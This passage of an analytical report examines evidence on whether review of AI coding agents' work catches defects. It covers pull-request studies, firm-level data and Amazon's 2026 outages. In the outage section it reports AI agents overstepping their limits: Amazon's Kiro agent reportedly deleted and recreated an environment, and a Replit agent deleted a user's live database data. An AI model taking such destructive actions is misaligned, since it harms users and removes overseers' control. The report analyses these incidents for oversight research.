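Suppose an agent's pull request in March adds a discount for orders "over $100", when the shop meant "$100 or more". In May, a customer complains and a developer corrects the comparison. The method traces the corrected line to the last commit that changed it before the fix, which is the agent's, and correctly attributes the bug to the agent.

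If a human colleague had renamed a variable on the same line in April, the basic method would attribute the agent's mistake to the colleague, whose commit was the last to touch the line. If the March code had left out the discount, the fix might only add lines, leaving no earlier line to trace. When a commit fixes the discount and also tidies up an unrelated function, the method may attribute the mistake to whoever wrote that function.

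These errors are common. Research cited by Rahman and colleagues found that "git blame" identifies the right origin in only 75% to 91% of cases when applied line by line. Up to 15% of bug fixes are tangled with unrelated changes. In one widely cited study of programming languages, 36% of the commits identified as bug fixes by keywords were not bug fixes.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used this method to compare 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects on GitHub. They started from AIDev and collected further pull requests up to 20 November 2025. They divided each project's period of agent activity into four equal parts and randomly sampled from the larger group in each part to get equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. They then counted how many pull requests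 of each kind contained at least one commit that the method identified as the source of a bug.

The agent share was lower in all four quarters, but the difference was statistically significant only in the fourth (p = 0.021), and the effect there was negligible in size. One such result in four tests is not very surprising. The study gives no good reason to think that agent pull requests introduced more bugs than human ones, but it doesn't show that they introduced fewer.

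The main weakness is the accuracy of the software used to identify commits that introduced bugs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues report that an earlier evaluation gave it a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67. If a set of projects had 100 commits that introduced bugs, the tool would find 67 of them and wrongly flag about 105 others. These errors make a real difference between agents and humans harder to see if they affect both groups equally, and could create a false difference if they don't. The two groups may also have done different work. Documentation was among the most common agent tasks, and correcting a typo in a manual is unlikely to introduce a bug.

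The agent share also fell over time, most clearly between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers got better at working with agents, or that the agents improved. Another possible explanation is that later pull requests had less time for their bugs to be found and fixed before data collection ended. This affects the trend more than the comparison between agents and humans, because agent and human pull requests from the same quarter had roughly the same amount of time.

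This result is hard to reconcile with the odds ratio of 1.62 from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. They checked that the later pull request was a fix, which removes one large source of error, but they looked only 30 days ahead. SZZ can catch later bugs but misidentifies many of them. For bugs that surface within a month, the verified fixes are probably the better evidence. Neither study shows whether anyone had reviewed the faulty changes properly.

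### Who reviewed the agents' work

GitHub records comments and approvals, so researchers can also use AIDev to study review. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars and found that 61.4% had no recorded review, another 23% had been reviewed only by AI agents, and 16% had any visible human participation.

Duma and colleagues could not distinguish a change that nobody read from one that a maintainer read carefully and merged without comment, so their result does not prove that people accept most AI code without looking at it. The total also includes pull requests that were never merged, so it is not the share of accepted code that went unreviewed.

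The comparison with human work in the same projects is more useful. In repositories with both kinds of pull request, 71.1% of the agent ones had a recorded review, compared with 65.5% of the human ones. Visible human participation was almost identical, at 30.1% for agent pull requests and 30.8% for human ones. Much of the low rate in the full sample therefore reflects the projects where agents were working, and it is weak evidence about whether a given team is more careless with AI code.

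The kind of human participation did differ. Humans were the only reviewers on 8% of the reviewed agent-written pull requests, compared with 25% of the reviewed human-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on agent work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of comments on human work. If oversight is measured by simply counting human comments, an instruction to rerun the tests counts as much as a detailed objection to the design.

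*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations attached to specific blocks of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Conversations that a human reviewer started about agent-written code had 11.8% more rounds than those about human-written code, with an average of about 1.97 comments compared with 1.76.

More discussion could mean closer scrutiny, but some of it was friction. In one exchange, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request, then explained that it could not create one. The reviewer complained that the agent should have said so before offering. The longer conversations also did not clearly lead to more repairs. When humans reviewed human code, 47.6% of conversations led to a related code change without any further exchange with an AI, compared with 17.5% when they reviewed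 agent code.

The 11.8% also covers only code that someone commented on. A team could discuss a few agent changes at length and merge the rest without review, which would raise both the number of rounds per conversation and the share of unreviewed changes.

A more direct test would link these review records to the later history of the code. Within the same projects, researchers could compare agent pull requests that a human had reviewed with similar ones that had no recorded review, and count the verified fixes to each over the same number of days. They would have to account for reviewers spending more time on risky changes, which might make reviewed code look worse. Duma and colleagues recommend combining review patterns with outcomes after the merge, but their study covers only the review.

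## Company work records: review load and later defects at 655 firms

Private companies often hold records of both code review and later defects. Their code hosts log who reviewed each change and how long it waited, and their issue trackers log the bugs people report afterwards. Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the activity of engineering teams, collects both kinds of record from its customers. Two Harvard economists have used its data to estimate how review and bug reports change when a firm starts using AI coding tools.

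Chen and Stratton's working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) has gone through several versions with different figures. The August version covers about 300 million work events, such as code commits, issue updates and calendar meetings, at 718 firms up to March 2026. According to Woodruff's essay *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the 14 November update covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026.

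### How the study isolates the effect of AI

Chen and Stratton assign each firm a single adoption date. In an earlier analysis for Jellyfish, they used the date a firm began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Jellyfish gets this date directly from the two tools. The 2026 paper adds data on Claude Code and estimates separate effects for AI assistants, which suggest code as a developer types or answer questions in a chat window, and for agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision.

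The study then uses difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of adopting agents. Suppose average review time rises from 20 hours to 33 at a firm that adopts agents in March, and from 20 to 22 over the same months at firms without agents. The 2-hour rise is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of adoption is 13 − 2 = 11 hours. The design is "staggered" because firms adopt at different times. A firm that adopts in September can serve as a comparison for the March adopter until then.

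The estimate is causal only if, without AI, review times and bug counts at early adopters would have moved in parallel with those at late adopters and non-adopters. Their starting levels can differ. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing to procurement. Before a firm buys an AI tool, it gathers information, gets security and legal approval and runs a small pilot, and the time this takes varies for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

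That is a reasonable argument, especially for firms that adopted a few months apart. It would fail if firms tended to buy agents when they also changed something else. The chief technology officer in He and colleagues' study told engineers to double their output with AI. If many firms did the same, the estimated effects of the tools would include the effects of that pressure. The comparison group also shrinks as more firms adopt, so estimates of the longest-run effects are based on fewer and probably less typical firms.

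Dating adoption by firm lets researchers study rework without knowing which individual changes AI wrote. Their estimates also include harm that a study of labelled changes would leave out. If reviewers are so busy with agent code that they miss a bug a colleague wrote by hand, missing that bug is still a result of adoption. But the estimate averages over everyone at the firm, including people who never open the tool, so effects look smaller than they would in a study of individual users.

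*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used a similar design for open-source projects. It matched repositories that adopted agents with comparable ones and dated adoption from the first agent-generated pull request. That date reflects actual use, whereas a firm may hold a licence for some time before its developers use it much.

A randomised trial would avoid most of these assumptions but has become difficult to run. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that when the research group METR tried to compare developers working with and without AI, many of the keenest users would no longer work without it. Those who agree to take part therefore poorly represent those who refuse. Comparing firms by when they adopted AI is probably the best available substitute.

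### More code and slower review

AI assistants had small effects. In the August version, they raised commits by 9%, and the increases in lines of code and pull requests were not statistically significant. Agents had much larger effects:

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues in Jira | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
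| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The August review figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the paper, and the November column comes from Woodruff. The 49% rise in review time reported in the press is correct for August but out of date. The November figure measures the time from submitting a pull request to its approval.

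Press accounts also say that requests for changes nearly doubled from 13%. This matches the August version, in which the share of pull requests where a reviewer asked for changes rose by 12 percentage points, from 13% to about 25%, a relative increase of 92%. Pull requests did not get significantly larger, so their size doesn't explain the increase.

Jira is a widely used program for tracking tasks, and a firm resolves an issue there once the code for it is in use. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12% of the baseline average, but the November estimate was 13.7%. The later data include newer agents and a different set of firms, either of which might explain the difference, but the August bound is not settled. In both versions, resolved issues grew much less than the amount of code did.

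*Writing vs shipping code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern among more than 500,000 developers on GitHub. According to Pipeline Mag, the paper estimates that with autonomous agents, commits rose by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%. Some of the extra code may be stuck in review. Developers may also be making more commits for the same amount of work, or putting more changes into each release.

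The longer review times do not necessarily mean that reviewers read more carefully. Code hosts record when an author opened a pull request and when somebody approved it, but not how long anyone spent looking at it. Woodruff reports that changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start and that the active review then took 58.5% longer. The active review can include hours spent waiting for the author to revise something.

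Labour estimates are a better measure of reviewers' attention. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4% after adoption, while coding labour fell by 22.7%. If the review estimate has the same base as the 35.7% rise in pull requests, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 ÷ 1.357 = 1.057). So reviewers seem to have barely kept up with the volume by spending much more of their working time on review. Most of the 56% increase in approval time would then be waiting.

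Firms can't easily shorten the review queue by assigning reviews to whoever is free. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms had assigned reviewers at random. One junior engineer the economists interviewed worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that person could look at the junior's work about once a week.

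By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms had used AI reviewers, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of the comments, Pipeline Mag reports. The 10.8% average is far below the 84% of pull requests that received AI review at He and colleagues' firm a month later, so it clearly covers very different workplaces.

A more recent LeadDev survey suggests that the review queue remains. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders polled, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure calls for some caution.

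### Why reviewers sent more work back

The obvious explanation is that agents produce worse drafts. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both how much code developers produce and its quality when it reaches review, and lower quality alone can create a bottleneck. If agents do produce worse drafts, hiring reviewers gives a firm only limited relief, because each draft still needs more repair.

Reviewers may also have become stricter. The junior engineer described a new rule requiring senior approval for AI-generated code, which the company introduced after AI-generated commits caused outages. Pipeline Mag treats stricter review as a serious rival explanation. It could explain the extra requests even if drafts didn't get worse, but it doesn't undermine the claim that adoption caused them. If a firm adopts agents, suffers outages and tightens its rules, the tighter rules are one of the effects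 of adoption.

Reviewers may also be requesting more changes because changes now take less work to make. A reviewer who once let a clumsy function name pass to spare a colleague an hour's work may ask for a fix when an agent can make it in a minute. Requests would then rise even if the number of defects stayed the same.

Even if every request reflected a real defect, the increase would not show whether reviewers were catching a larger share of defects. The table below uses the 13% and 25% from the August version and adds invented numbers of escaped defects. For simplicity, each faulty pull request has one defect, and people eventually find every escaped defect.

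| Per 100 pull requests | Before agents | After: few escape | After: twice as many escape | After: many escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects that review catches | 13 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Defects that people find later | 7 | 7 | 14 | 25 |
| Defects at the time of review | 20 | 32 | 39 | 50 |
| **Catch rate** | **65%** | **78%** | **64%** | **50%** |

All three "after" columns have 25 requests, so a manager would also need the later defects to tell improved review from a decline. In the third column, the catch rate has hardly changed, but users encounter twice as many bugs because the work was worse when it arrived. The reviewers are doing as well as before, but the firm has a larger oversight gap because the work now needs more review than they can provide.

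### No clear rise in bug reports

The November version measures later defects by the number of Jira bug reports per developer. According to Woodruff, that number did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimate was a very slight decrease. The day before he read the paper, Woodruff had published an essay claiming that most teams respond to AI by rubber-stamping changes and that what they ship breaks more often. He withdrew both claims for these firms.

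If the pull-request figure is also per developer, bug reports per pull request fell by about 26%, since pull requests rose 35.7% and bug reports stayed flat. Some of that fall could come from developers splitting the same work into more pull requests. Dividing bug reports by resolved issues instead avoids most of this problem and gives a fall of about 12%. Neither calculation points to a large increase in escaped defects.

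That is good news, but the estimate for bug reports isn't statistically significant, so a real change is still possible. Chen and Stratton's August estimate for engineering employment was also close to zero, yet it could not exclude a fall of up to 13.8%.

Jira reports are also only loosely related to failures of review. A tester may file one before release, and a serious outage and a misaligned button can each count as one report. A team with a long queue may fix bugs without reporting them. The paper has no data on service failures, which companies log separately as incidents. Woodruff also suspects that firms paying for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

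Jellyfish looked at other signs of rework in a joint analysis with OpenAI. Bug fixes made up a larger fraction of pull requests at companies with high AI adoption, which might mean that AI was causing more bugs or helping teams clear old ones. Reverts, which usually follow a critical failure, did not rise comparably. This fits the flat bug reports fairly well, but the analysis compares companies by how much AI they use, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

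### Faros AI's much worse figures

A second analytics company, Faros AI, paints a bleaker picture. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. It tracks what happened as teams moved from low to high AI adoption, according to Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*. The main changes were as follows:

| Measure | Change with high AI adoption |
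|---|---|
| Large projects completed per developer | +66% |
| Size of pull requests | +51% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Median review time | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |

The most alarming figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, doesn't fit with the others. For that ratio to rise so much while monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. But Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a 16.2% increase in the rate of merging pull requests among the gains from AI. With 16.2% more pull requests, 57.9% more incidents would raise the ratio by about 36%.

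The most likely explanation is that the figures come from different averages or different sets of teams. Suppose a small team has one incident in a month with 50 pull requests, and one incident in a later month with five. Its ratio of incidents to pull requests rises tenfold, although the number of incidents is the same. A few teams like this can dominate an average of team ratios. The two bug figures are consistent with each other, since together they imply about 20% more pull requests per developer, so they deserve more weight than the tripling of incidents.

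Osmani notes that average review time only roughly doubled, even though the median rose more than fivefold. Both can be true if most changes used to get approval within an hour or so while a few waited for weeks. When the quick ones start taking half a day, the median rises far more than the average.

The 31% is a relative increase, not the share of pull requests that skipped review. If the number of unreviewed merges rose by 31% and total merges rose by 16.2%, the unreviewed share rose by about 13%, for example from 20% to 22.5%. Osmani also describes the defect rate per developer as going "from 9% to 54%". These figures look like the increases in two successive Faros reports, since Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives a 9% rise in bugs as a finding of the 2025 edition.

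### Why high and low AI use are hard to compare

Faros stresses that it measured outcomes directly rather than by survey. This avoids the faulty memory that affects the DORA survey, but it doesn't show what caused the outcomes. Faros also sells software for managing AI-assisted engineering, so it benefits if managers worry about these problems. GitClear and Jellyfish are in much the same position.

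Teams or their managers choose how much AI to use. A team may turn to agents because it has a product launch coming up, and launches cause incidents with or without AI. Comparing the same team at low and high use removes fixed differences between teams, such as a fragile old codebase, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of a launch happening at the same time. Teams also generally use more AI now than two years ago, so anything else that changed over those years can look like an effect of AI unless the analysis compares each team with others in the same months.

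Larger changes are another problem, because a pull request with more code has more places for a bug. If Faros measures size in lines, the 28.7% rise in bugs per pull request and the 51% rise in size imply about 15% fewer bugs per line, so the code itself may have been no worse than before. Users still suffer from the extra bugs, though, and large changes are harder to review, so a firm may well want to limit their size.

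Users and non-users of an AI tool may also be doing different work. At Jellyfish, 18 engineers used an AI review tool called Bugbot and 54 did not. The average pull request was 268 lines long among the users and 1,481 among the others. A review tool alone is unlikely to have made changes 82% smaller, so the two groups were probably doing different jobs. Jellyfish itself warns of selection bias.

That comparison also shows how much local habits affect the records. Reviewers at Jellyfish requested changes on just over 3% of pull requests in both groups, compared with the 13% baseline among the firms in Chen and Stratton's study. They may be lenient or prefer to leave a comment without formally requesting changes. A firm can compare its rate with its own past rates, but it would learn very little from comparing it with another firm's.

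Changes in logging can make recorded defects rise when actual defects have not. If a team connects its incident tracker to its analytics software in the same month that it buys agents and sets up an AI tool to file a bug for every error alert, its recorded incidents and bugs will both go up, even if the product has become more reliable. Mozilla's surge in security fixes was similar, though the count was accurate, because AI found defects that had been there all along.

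Chen and Stratton's design handles some of these problems better than a before-and-after comparison because firms that have not yet adopted agents show what was happening across the industry in the same months. It is less useful when a firm changes its deadlines or logging on the day it adopts agents. In those cases, researchers need to know what else the firm did.

### Reading review load and defects together

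Most engineering dashboards show how long a pull request took to get approved, but that time can rise even as reviewers spend less time on each change. Suppose ten reviewers handle 100 changes a week and each spends five hours reviewing, which averages 30 minutes per change. A year later there are 200 changes a week and each reviewer spends six hours, so the average has fallen by 40% to 18 minutes. Over the same year, the typical wait for approval may have grown from one day to three.

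If later defects per change also rise, and the firm has not changed how it looks for them, that is fairly strong evidence that review has become inadequate. If defects stay flat, the records fit several explanations, as they did at the firm studied by He and colleagues, where human review became less common while reverts stayed roughly level.

Review looks healthier at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study. Reviewers requested more changes, review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, and bug reports did not clearly rise. These results suggest that review was catching many of the extra problems in AI-assisted work, but with long delays. Woodruff calls it a working safeguard under heavy load. That seems right for the average firm, though review could have collapsed at some firms without this being visible in the average.

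Faros's records are more worrying but harder to interpret. Most changes wait longer for review and more changes skip it, which is what one would expect if people had started bypassing review to avoid the wait. More bugs per pull request would also fit that explanation. However, unreviewed changes and bugs could also both increase if teams skipped review only for trivial changes and the bugs came from other changes. To find out whether the unreviewed changes are responsible, Faros would need to link the bugs to the pull requests that caused them and compare changes of similar size and risk.

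Firms will be under some pressure to eliminate review delays. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's simulations show software output rising by 57.8% over the five years to 2031 if review continues at its current pace, but by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. A firm could speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or it could let more changes through automatically. Either approach would shorten the time to approval, and it might take months of bug reports to tell whether a firm had improved review or mostly stopped doing it.

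## Amazon's 2026 outages and the dispute over whether AI caused them

When a service goes down, engineers investigate and write up what they find. The write-up can explain a particular outage in a way that averages over hundreds of firms can't, so it should be a good place to learn whether review failed. Amazon had several well-publicised incidents in late 2025 and early 2026, and people still disagree about whether AI caused them, partly because they dispute the facts but mostly because they differ on what "caused" means.

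### Two rounds of reports and denials

The first dispute concerned Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours, that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

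Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action, and that the interruption affected one service in one region. It did not deny that Kiro had made the change. The newspaper also reported a second incident, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

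The second dispute began in March 2026, after four severe incidents hit Amazon's retail site in a week. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, which led to the loss of about 120,000 orders. On 5 March, a six-hour outage locked shoppers out of checkout and their accounts, which led to the loss of 6.3 million orders. The order counts come from NDTV, which was citing a Business Insider report on internal documents.

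Amazon discussed the outages at its weekly retail technology meeting on 10 March. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, perhaps because it was wrong or embarrassing.

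Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This was probably the 2 March incident, which NDTV says Amazon's AI assistant Q partly triggered.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon was describing outages from one week in March, whereas the deleted line covered several months. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written". Amazon could be right about that week even if AI-written changes had contributed to earlier incidents, though the deleted line alone doesn't establish that they had.

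Amazon's claim that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. It said the real problem was that its systems let one team's mistake spread too far. Fixing that may well be most useful, but the engineer made the mistake by following an AI tool's advice. Quinn, a long-time commentator on AWS, complains in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that the company blames its engineers to protect the reputation of its AI products. Whatever the motive, the same incident can be both a "user error" and an "AI error".

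### What happened to the approval rules

The most widely repeated claim was that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) traces the claim to a reported email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement.

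Amazon did reportedly tighten review in another way, through a 90-day "code safety reset" that NDTV says covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers changing those systems had to get two people to review their work, use an internal documentation and approval tool, and pass automated checks against Amazon's reliability rules. These requirements reportedly applied whether or not anyone had used AI. Amazon could therefore truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users while requiring many of them to get more review than before.

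A reset like this makes later incident counts harder to interpret. Two reviewers may catch more defects than one, but extra approvals slow releases, and a team that deploys half as often will tend to have fewer outages even if its reviews catch no more defects. To separate the two effects, Amazon would have to compare incidents per change as well as incidents per week, and account for any difference in the size of the changes.

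### Four meanings of "AI caused the outage"

People use the phrase for at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| AI wrote the faulty change | A record of what AI wrote, and a demonstration that this part caused the failure |
| AI gave advice that a person followed | The conversation, the source of the advice, and a reason to think the person would otherwise have acted differently |
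| An agent acted with too much permission | A log of the agent's actions, its access settings and any requests for authorisation |
| A reviewer approved a change they should have stopped | The review record, what the reviewer could see, and a judgement about whether a competent reviewer would have caught the problem |

Several explanations can be true of the same outage. For example, an agent might write a bad database change, a tired reviewer might approve it, and the agent might have permission to run it.

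If AI wrote a faulty change, that is some evidence about the quality of work submitted for review, but very little about how well the change was reviewed. It might have been reviewed carefully, carelessly or not at all.

In the wiki incident, the tool gave bad advice. The engineer was in one sense the reviewer, and accepted the tool's answer without discovering that it was out of date. Code hosts don't normally log this kind of review. If the engineer then opened a pull request, a colleague might see a plausible new setting and not know that it came from an old wiki page.

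The Kiro incident was mainly a permissions problem. According to Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, Amazon said that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had more permissions than usual. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that the agent's change had not needed a second person's approval. If so, the oversight gap was a missing review, and a catch rate would leave the incident out because no reviewer had the chance to catch anything.

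*AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) gives a clearer example of the same problem. In 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted data from a user's application database. Replit did not adequately separate development data from live data at the time, so a more attentive code reviewer would not have helped much. Replit responded by separating the two kinds of data by default and keeping the agent away from live data during development.

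The public accounts of Amazon's incidents don't establish that a reviewer approved something they should have stopped, which is the only claim that bears directly on the catch rate. According to the internal documents, someone deployed a change on 5 March without using the formal documentation and approval process. That outage lost Amazon more than 50 times as many orders as the one involving Q. If the documents are right, the problem that lost Amazon the most orders that week was a change that bypassed a required check, and adding a second reviewer helps only if engineers can't bypass review altogether.

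These distinctions are easily lost as a story spreads. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a database of AI incidents. Its machine-written entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), attributes the outages to "Inadequate review of AI-generated code" and says they affected AWS. Amazon disputes that AWS was affected and that AI wrote the code. A researcher who counted such entries would include a review failure that nobody has demonstrated.

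### An outage caused by ordinary automation

A much larger AWS failure shows why knowing the technical cause is not enough. On 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable for almost three hours in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Related problems continued into the following afternoon.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a race condition, a bug that appears only when separate processes act in an unlucky order. The bug was in the software that maintains DNS records, which tell other computers where to find a service. One program writes plans for these records, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. The failure unfolded as follows:

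1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The delayed copy, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up process deleted that old plan, which was now the live one, and left the service with no addresses.

The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it manually. AWS disabled the two programs worldwide until it could fix the bug and add protections.

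Hall points out that the published cause is a defect in automation, not AI-written code. It was probably also an escaped defect, since a company like AWS would normally review such code before using it. The summary explains the failure minute by minute, but it doesn't identify the change that introduced the bug, who or what wrote it, or how anyone reviewed it, so it gives almost no basis for judging the review.

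Bugs can also stay hidden for months, so the date of an outage may not show when the faulty code was released. On 12 November 2026, a Windows defect disrupted Exchange Online, Teams and other Microsoft services. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the defect surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Woodruff's *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026) reports that a fix shipped in July introduced the defect, and that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

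By November, rolling back the July change was no longer a practical fix, so a count of rollbacks would miss this failure. A monthly count of outages would include it, but under November, even though the relevant review took place in July or earlier.

### Why asking managers doesn't settle it

One way to try to avoid these difficulties is to survey people who presumably know what happened. The debugging company Undo surveyed 300 senior leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026. In that survey, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, according to *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

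A figure this high could arise without AI, because large companies make so many changes that most would have at least one incident anyway. Suppose a company makes 165 AI-assisted changes in six months, each with an independent 1% chance of causing an incident. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99^165, or 81%. A company with 165 human-written changes and the same failure rate would have the same chance. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) that "The bar for AI code is the human error rate", but the 81% figure does not compare AI-assisted changes with human-written ones.

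"Linked to" could mean any of the four claims. One Amazon manager might count the wiki incident because an engineer followed an AI tool's advice, while another might exclude it because Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI. Undo could not tell from either answer whether a reviewer had missed anything.

The managers may not know the causes very well either. In the same survey, 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's root cause. If so, some of the diagnoses behind the 81% may also be wrong. Undo also sells debugging tools, so it benefits if people believe AI creates bugs that are hard to diagnose. The survey is decent evidence that engineering leaders worry about AI-related failures, but it can't show how often AI causes them. Comparing many firms over time is a better way to estimate AI's overall effect.

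### What incident reports would need to record

Post-incident reports could provide better evidence if companies recorded the path of the faulty change as carefully as the technical failure. For an oversight metric, each report would need:

- the change that introduced the defect and its date, separately from the event that triggered the outage
- what AI did, such as writing code, giving advice or taking an action, with the relevant logs
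- the permissions that the person or agent had at the time
- which reviews the rules required, which took place, and whether a human or an AI carried them out
- what the reviewers could see, what they objected to, and whether anyone overrode them
- how and when someone discovered the defect

The hardest judgement is whether the reviewer should have caught the bug, because a bug looks obvious once it has taken down a website. One solution is to mix the faulty change with several sound ones and give them all to reviewers who don't know about the outage. If most of them also approve the faulty change, better testing or tighter permissions would probably help more than telling reviewers to be more careful.

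Information recorded before the change goes live would help with this. Hall wants every pull request to explain what behaviour changes, what happens if a dependency is slow or fails, and how the team will notice a problem and undo the change. An investigator could then check whether the author had considered the failure and whether the reviewer had enough information to question it. In hindsight, the question about slow dependencies would have been worth asking about the DynamoDB code.

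Companies should also keep earlier drafts. Amazon's deleted line would be easier to explain if the document had listed the incidents behind it and the editor had said why they removed it.

Even from excellent incident reports, we can't tell whether AI-assisted changes fail more often unless we also know how many changes were made with and without AI. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a quarter, 8,000 of them AI-assisted, and has 12 incidents, nine of which involve AI-assisted changes. The incident rate is then lower for AI-assisted changes, at 9 ÷ 8,000, or about 0.11%, than for the rest, at 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. To assess review, the company would also have to group the changes by how much review they received.

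Public reports are a poor sample for measuring whether AI-assisted work is adequately reviewed. AWS commits to publishing a summary only after an issue with broad and significant customer impact, and its archive lists 18 from April 2011 to October 2025. The Cost Explorer interruption isn't among them. Failures that a second safeguard contained are the most likely to be missing, although they may reveal as much about review as major outages do.

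Amazon's internal records should be more useful. Amazon says its long-running Correction of Error process examines incidents "irrespective of customer impact", so the records can include small failures as well as large ones. The company seems aware of the measurement problem. In October 2026 it published a memo to its software engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026). The memo recommends measuring long-term outcomes but concedes that these can be delayed and "hard to isolate from other trends". It also calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", but says they correlate well with results for now. Amazon could test that correlation by linking its error reports to the review history of each change, including changes that never caused an incident.

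## Corrections to reports, court filings and research papers

Amazon can try to link an error to the review history of the change that caused it, but documents such as legal briefs and consultants' reports seldom come with a record of who checked the drafts. The person who finds the mistake is often an outsider, such as a judge or a reader who tries to look up a reference.

### Time spent fixing office work

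Offices keep few records of rework, so researchers have mostly asked workers about it. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed full-time US desk workers about "workslop", their word for AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% of 1,150 respondents had received some in the previous month, and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, respondents thought 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. A third BetterUp page gives a sample of 1,004. Fortune (2025) described the survey as ongoing, so the larger sample probably includes later answers.

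BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people (4,000 affected × $186 × 12). This is hard to reconcile with respondents' average estimate that 15.4% of the work they receive is workslop. If the 60% who had received none counted as zero, the other 40% must have put the share at 38.5% on average. But at $48 an hour, $186 covers only two incidents a month, which would mean these people receive about five pieces of work a month in total. Respondents were probably guessing at the percentages.

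They also had to judge whether a piece of work was bad and whether AI had written it. Someone who receives a vague slide deck may blame AI when the colleague who wrote it was just lazy.

In November 2025, the software company Workday surveyed 3,200 full-time employees and leaders across several continents. Quartz reports that 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, but that about 37% of the saved time went on correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output. At that rate, someone who saved five hours would keep a little over three. Even so, 77% of employees reported higher productivity over the previous year, according to HCAMag's *AI productivity gains offset by rework costs, study finds*.

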